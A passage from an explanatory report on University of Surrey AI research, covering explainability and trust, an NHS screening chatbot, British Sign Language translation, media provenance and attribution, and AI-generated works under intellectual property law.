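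The "£500" in that rule is hard to learn because logic programs handle categories better than measurements. *Numerical-Symbolic Learning from Biomedical Data* (2025) tests three ILP systems, NumLog, PyGol and NumSynth, on biomedical data, where many useful facts are measurements and datasets are often small. The three systems handled numerical features and extracted meaningful rules more efficiently than traditional approaches. Varghese and Tamaddoni-Nezhad also use PyGol to predict quantities with readable rules, in a paper listed in *Accepted Papers* (2025), the programme for IJCLR, a conference on learning and reasoning.

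These results measure how well the programs learn, not whether doctors understand the rules or make better decisions with them. That would have to be tested with doctors. A model may need hundreds of rules, and people can hold only about six or seven items in working memory, so length alone could make the rules too hard to understand. A readable rule can also be as unfair as the hiring model's penalty for career gaps.

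### Explanation and trust

Much of this research assumes that people will trust a system more if it explains itself. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, tested this assumption by pooling 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) under the model that allows the true effect to vary between studies. The link is therefore real but small, with explainability accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

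Even that figure may make explanations look more useful than they are. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and people who already like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. More importantly, a correlation with trust counts trust in a system that is wrong as a gain. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide, from "trust enforcement", which selects information to win them over. Their definition of trust includes both, so the pooled result cannot show how much of the trust was warranted.

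Atf and Lewis also describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. They take this as a warning that explanations can lead people to rely on bad information. Whether the result supports that warning depends on how the model labelled the claims, since someone who trusts a model that correctly labels a claim as false has made no mistake. A better experiment would record whether people accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

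People sometimes trust a tool for reasons other than its explanations. In Vienna, Cech and Wagner worked with residents to design a tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how it calculated the figures, but the account did little to change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had built it.

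### The NHS screening chatbot

Patients in a Surrey study of an NHS chatbot called Asa also cared about who was behind the system and what it claimed to be. Asa contacts patients on WhatsApp, invites them to cervical cancer screening and books their appointments. Its main job is administrative, but it also offers to answer questions about screening. The pilot's partners were the local NHS board, a federation of Islington GPs, the technology company SPRYT and the University of Surrey (Say, *North Central London ICB uses WhatsApp with AI for cancer screening appointments*). According to an information sheet for patients in the research (University of Surrey, 2023), around a third of people invited to screening do not attend, and difficulty booking may be one reason.

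For *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot*, Dippold, Ghosh and Mold (2026) interviewed seven patients at the trial site and surveyed 300 people eligible for NHS screening. They sorted the answers using an existing framework for rapport, meaning how well people feel they get along with whoever is addressing them. The University of Surrey announced the results in June 2026. Their only visible link to the institute is that they appear in the university's list of institute news, so this study too is best credited to the university.

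Patients who liked the chatbot Asa found it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful", according to the University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026). Several said it was easier to tell a chatbot with a woman's name about private matters, such as cancelling because of a period, than to tell a male receptionist. Many objected to follow-up messages within 24 hours, and to phrases such as "Let's book you in", which they found aggressive. The pressure to reply quickly seemed especially unfair to people with mental health problems or demanding caring duties.

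The most consistent complaints were about ethics, including data security and impersonation. Asa introduced itself as an AI receptionist but also invited patients to chat "as if I am a real person". This was presumably meant to put people at ease, but many found it suspicious. Dippold and colleagues found that human-like features affected every part of rapport, positively or negatively.

Unlike the SAGE evaluation, this study asked the people the system is meant for. Seven interviews are enough to find problems that a designer would miss, but too few to show how common they are among Asa's users, and the survey's 300 respondents were people eligible for screening, not specifically Asa's users. The study measured perceptions rather than attendance, so the "risk" in the university's headline is an inference. A reminder that patients find pushy could put some of them off and still increase bookings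 overall. The surgery could test this by sending patients different wordings at random and comparing how many attend.

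## Sign language AI and tools that credit the makers of media

The patients who disliked Asa's wording saw it after someone else had written it. Surrey's sign language researchers promise to involve their intended users, mainly people who use British Sign Language (BSL), much earlier. RNID, a UK charity for deaf people, puts the number of BSL users at about 151,000 in *AI and British Sign Language* (2025). Of these, 87,000 are deaf and 21,000 use BSL as their main language.

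### Why signs are not words

BSL has its own grammar and no written form. To write it down, researchers usually use glosses, which are labels for individual signs. Translation is more complicated than a two-step process in which software writes down the gloss for each sign it recognises and then turns the string of glosses into English.

This loses a lot of the language. Only about 60% of signs in spontaneous BSL are the kind a dictionary could list, according to Brown, Ranum and colleagues (2026) in *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit*. Much of the rest is pointing, signs that depict an object's shape or movement, and enactment, where the signer takes on somebody's role. The eyebrows, mouth, head and body add meaning at the same time as the hands, so there is often no single correct order for writing it all down.

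A woman signing about an argument between her sister and a landlord might place her sister on her left and the landlord on her right. From then on, a point to the left means "she". In her next story, the same point could mean a dog. Because the point has no fixed meaning, software can't translate it just by matching signs to words, and has to keep track of who or what is in each place.

### Interpreters and conversation

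The biggest source of BSL video is BOBSL, a collection of over 1,400 hours of interpreted BBC programmes with 37 signers, according to *Recognising BSL Fingerspelling in Continuous Signing Sequences* (2026). Its size and English subtitles make it attractive to AI researchers.

But interpreting at broadcast speed is hard, and Brown and colleagues expect the results to contain omissions, substitutions and stock phrases. They cite research suggesting that hearing interpreters follow the structure of the English more closely than deaf interpreters do. Subtitles often shorten the speech, so a model trained on these pairs learns to match hurried BSL with condensed English. Television interpreters also have nobody to talk to, whereas deaf people in conversation take turns, nod to show they are following, and stop to clear up misunderstandings.

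The BSL Corpus is one collection of such conversations, but linguists have annotated only about 15% of its video because the work is so slow. Videos from social media are plentiful, but researchers often don't know whether the signers are fluent or would consent.

### SignGPT

SignGPT is Surrey's attempt to overcome this shortage. It aims to translate in both directions between BSL and English, with a photorealistic digital person producing the signing. The University of Surrey's *SignGPT* (2025) announced an award of £8.45 million from EPSRC in January 2025. Surrey leads the project with the University of Oxford and the Deafness, Cognition and Language Research Centre at University College London (UCL). The announcement says the project will last five years, but SignGPT's *Building Generative Predictive Transformers for Sign Language* gives dates of May 2025 to April 2031, which is six years.

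The team plans to build the world's largest sign language dataset, and most of its early work has gone into tools for labelling video faster. One tool cuts continuous signing into separate signs by marking where each begins and ends. The method behind it has matched human annotators' boundaries with up to 85% accuracy on some datasets. A second tool compares each segment with a dictionary of known signs. It uses a network that learned to reconstruct the signer's skeleton from video, which makes it less sensitive to the signer's appearance. Linguists can then review the proposed labels in their usual annotation software.

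The translation model is at an earlier stage. Brown and colleagues want it to learn directly from signing by making predictions, much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and to use glosses as only one of several kinds of label. Their May 2026 paper describes this design but reports no translation results.

In January 2026, the University of Surrey's *Sign language AI to focus on real Deaf conversations* announced Understanding Multilingual Communication Spaces, a project separate from SignGPT, with about £3.5 million from UK and Japanese funders for 2026 to 2031. Surrey professor Richard Bowden leads both projects. Researchers from Surrey, Heriot-Watt, UCL and four Japanese institutions will record conversations between Deaf people to develop real-time translation across BSL, Japanese Sign Language, English and Japanese. The shift in thinking extends to SignGPT, whose own paper also argues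 for conversational data, but the newer grant funds the new recordings.

### What the software can do so far

In *What's the Point?*, Ranum, Hadfield and Bowden (2026) provide the best test of the problem with the sister and the landlord. They ran an existing BSL recogniser on six hours of interpreted BBC programmes. At least a tenth of the signs were pointing signs, and the recogniser detected 6.1% of them. The usual way of scoring this recogniser leaves out most pointing signs, so the failure was easy to miss. Their work is feeding into SignGPT's toolkit.

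The researchers added two components without retraining the recogniser. A detector, trained on conversations in British and German sign languages, estimates whether a movement is a pointing sign. A memory then groups the pointing signs that seem to refer to the same person or thing. Both make the recogniser more likely to choose words such as "she" or "there".

| System | Pointing signs recovered | Error rate, pointing | Error rate, all signs |
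|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 6.1% | 96.3% | 70.5% |
| With detector | 61.5% | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| With detector and memory | 71.2% | 59.6% | 68.3% |

This is a big improvement for pointing signs but a small one overall. The error rate is still 68.3%, or roughly two mistakes for every three signs. The scoring is also lenient, because for most pointing signs any pointing word counts as correct, such as "they" for "me". The researchers also seem to have chosen the strength of the two pushes by looking for the lowest error on the same BBC footage, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

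The detector's results also give some evidence that interpreted signing differs from conversation between Deaf people. At its standard setting, the detector found 70% of the pointing signs in BSL conversations between Deaf people but only 52% in the interpreted BBC footage. The labelling rules and recording conditions also differed, and could have contributed to the gap or caused it.

A second paper from the group, *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the whole field has been overestimating its progress. Researchers normally score translations with BLEU-4, which counts how many runs of up to four words a translation shares with a human one. Ranum, Fish and colleagues tested six systems on German and Chinese sign languages and hid parts of the signer. With the hands hidden, three of the systems kept 80% to 83% of their score on the German videos. With both the hands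 and face hidden, the five systems trained without glosses still averaged about 7.3 points. That is more than the 2.5 points between the best and worst of the six systems when everything was visible.

The systems had apparently learned what sentences in the dataset tend to look like. About 37% of the BLEU-4 score came from function words such as prepositions, many of which have no matching sign and are easy to guess.

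Ranum and colleagues propose a comprehension test instead. A language model writes multiple-choice questions from the human translation, then answers them using only the machine's translation. The best system scored 65.5% on the German videos and 61.6% on the Chinese. The other five scored between 52.6% and 56.2% on the German, too close to rank, and between 11.6% and 41.2% on the Chinese.

The winner was the only system trained with glosses, so SignGPT probably shouldn't rush to abandon them. The new test doesn't remove guessing either. With the hands hidden, systems kept 64% to 80% of their comprehension score on the German videos, against 4% to 16% on the Chinese, so the German dataset seems poorly suited to measuring comprehension, whatever the scoring method. The researchers checked their test against people's judgements of written translations and paraphrases, not Deaf signers' judgements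 of sign translations. SignGPT plans to have qualified deaf translators assess its output.

### Who decides

Bowden criticises the field in *Lost in translation* (O'Dell, 2025), saying that "people try and solve a problem that they don't understand" and that hearing developers often know nothing about BSL. The SignGPT team includes Deaf researchers and wants to recruit more people whose main language is BSL. Kearsy Cormier, a UCL linguist on the project, says it should prepare Deaf researchers to lead the field. The head of the Royal Association for Deaf People, a partner, endorsed the award.

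All of this gives Deaf people jobs and influence, but neither the announcement nor the team's paper describes a Deaf person or organisation with the power to change the project's aims or block a release.

The British Deaf Association (2025), the community's main representative body, asks for something close to this in a discussion paper. The association neither supports nor opposes AI for BSL, but expects deaf signers to be "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers" in anything that affects their language. It fears that models will favour the most common signs and erode regional ones, that developers will use videos of signers without proper consent, and that human translators will lose work. It also objects to the field's focus on translating English into BSL, as if deaf people mainly needed to receive messages from the hearing majority. SignGPT's plan to translate both ways partly addresses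 this objection.

The British Deaf Association names Signapse, a company that sells AI translation into BSL, when it asks who sets the industry's priorities. It asks separately where the profits will go. It does not name SignGPT. Slator's *A Research Collab to Use Non-Mediated Sign Language for AI Training* notes that Bowden co-founded Signapse. The company is also an industrial partner in the UK-Japan project. Such arrangements are common in university engineering, but they give more reason to ask about profits.

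Similar concerns exist outside the UK. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, by Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024), is a Deaf-led call for the field to rethink its research agendas. In *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a survey of deaf and hard-of-hearing people in many countries, participants saw potential for greater independence, but many worried about wrong translations and about research dominated by hearing people. In *BSL Is Not for Sale* (2025), Hickman, Hagerty and Powell argue for a Deaf-led approach to buying these systems.

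SignGPT comes closest to replying in its paper, which cites Desai and colleagues and promises applications "co-created with deaf communities", and by helping to fund a public dialogue on AI and BSL. RNID's *Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins* (2026) announced the dialogue in March. RNID coordinates it with seven other charities, including the British Deaf Association. Participants will learn what the technology can do and then advise government and industry on its use. RNID suggests that most people might accept an avatar for train information but not for a cancer diagnosis. By September the partners were recruiting, according to RNID's *BSL signers invited to take part in groundbreaking AI project* (2026).

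The dialogue is a serious effort, but it started more than a year after SignGPT won its grant. The project is only partly people-centred in the stricter sense, which depends on what came first. Deaf organisations were partners when Surrey announced the award, but the wider community is being asked where such systems belong only after the researchers have decided to build one. The announcement of the dialogue does not commit SignGPT to following the advice.

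### Following one image

The British Deaf Association also asks whether the people whose signing trains these systems will be paid, and who will protect their likeness. SignGPT's toolkit can already transfer one person's signing onto another person's appearance, which protects the signer's privacy but also hides whose signing it was.

John Collomosse, a professor at CVSSP who also works for Adobe, studies the same problem for pictures. Much of his research is on content provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed.

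When a photographer publishes a picture, her software can attach a cryptographically signed record of who took it and what edits she made. The main standard for such records is C2PA, which Adobe helped to found. If anyone alters the picture or the record without signing the change, the two no longer match. The signature proves who signed the record and that the record is intact, but not that the photograph isn't misleading.

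If somebody posts the heron photograph on a site that strips out the attached data, an invisible watermark in the pixels can survive and carry an identifier that leads back to the record in a database. A fingerprint can also be used to find the record, without changing the picture. Software computes a short numerical summary of the image and searches for the closest match on file. It helps to use both methods, because a watermark works only if somebody added it beforehand and fingerprint matching can mix up two very similar photographs.

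Credit is harder to assign when an image generator makes a new picture. EKILA, a system that Collomosse and colleagues at Surrey and Adobe published in 2023, was an early attempt to pay the people whose work was used to train the generator. It found the training images that looked most like the generated picture and divided the credit among them. Provenance records then linked each of these images to its owner, and blockchain tokens recorded the rights and could direct royalties.

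However, resemblance does not prove that a training image caused the output. If 500 photographers had photographed similar herons, the generator might have drawn the same bird without this photographer's picture, even if hers was the closest match. Her picture might also have helped the model learn how reeds reflect in water, and so influenced thousands of images without herons. Measuring her contribution directly would require retraining the model without her photograph and comparing the results, which is far too expensive to do for every image.

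In 2024, Collomosse, Vishal Asnani and others developed ProMark, which adds watermarks to training images so that the model learns to reproduce them. A particular watermark in a generated image is evidence of a causal link to the group of training images that carried it. The method can handle up to 65,536 different watermarks, which is enough for the artists or styles in a modest collection but far fewer than the number of images used to train a large commercial model. It also doesn't work for models already trained on unmarked images.

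### Programmes that change for each viewer

AI4ME, Surrey's partnership with the BBC, applies AI to whole programmes. It treats a programme as a set of separate objects, such as dialogue, music and shots, which software can combine differently for each viewer. Someone who is hard of hearing could have the dialogue raised above the background noise, and someone with only ten minutes could watch a shorter cut. In November 2024 the University of Surrey presented the results as tools for "accessible, personalised media experiences for all". Personalisation makes provenance more important, because two people arguing about a news report may have seen different versions of it.

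### Protecting what machines make

Ryan Abbott, the Surrey law professor who wrote *The Reasonable Robot*, asks who should own what an AI system produces. He thinks the law should treat work the same way whether a person or a machine did it. Patents and copyright exist to encourage useful work, and he argues that protecting AI output would encourage people to build and use systems that produce more of it. He also wants patent applicants to name an AI system as the inventor when it did the inventing, with its owner holding the patent, so that nobody takes credit for work they did not do.

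The main objection is that machines do not need incentives. Companies already spend heavily on AI without this protection, and new rights over pictures that cost almost nothing to make could crowd out human artists with a mass of protected material. Abbott answers that the incentive is meant for the people behind the machine. That argument is stronger for a new drug, which needs years of costly trials, than for a picture.

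Courts have mostly rejected the idea that a machine can be an inventor or author. Abbott led a series of test cases for Stephen Thaler, who said that his AI system DABUS had made two inventions by itself. The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2023 that an inventor must be a person. A German court "allows patents for AI-generated inventions", as the University of Surrey announced in July 2024, but the court still required the application to name a human inventor. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

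UK copyright law is closer to Abbott's position. Since 1988 it has given computer-generated works with no human author 50 years of protection, and the rights belong to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish this rule. In April 2025 the University of Surrey publicised Abbott's warning that the UK "must protect AI-generated works to safeguard creative industries".

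His aim and Collomosse's need not conflict. A film studio can own a film and still pay the novelist whose book it adapted, and both men want an honest record of who or what made a work. Their aims would conflict if lawmakers adopted only Abbott's. The photographer would then compete with copyrighted heron images made by a machine that had learned partly from her photographs, and she would get nothing for them. Parliament could make payment for training images a condition of the copyright, but this would still require a reliable way to work out whose images had contributed.
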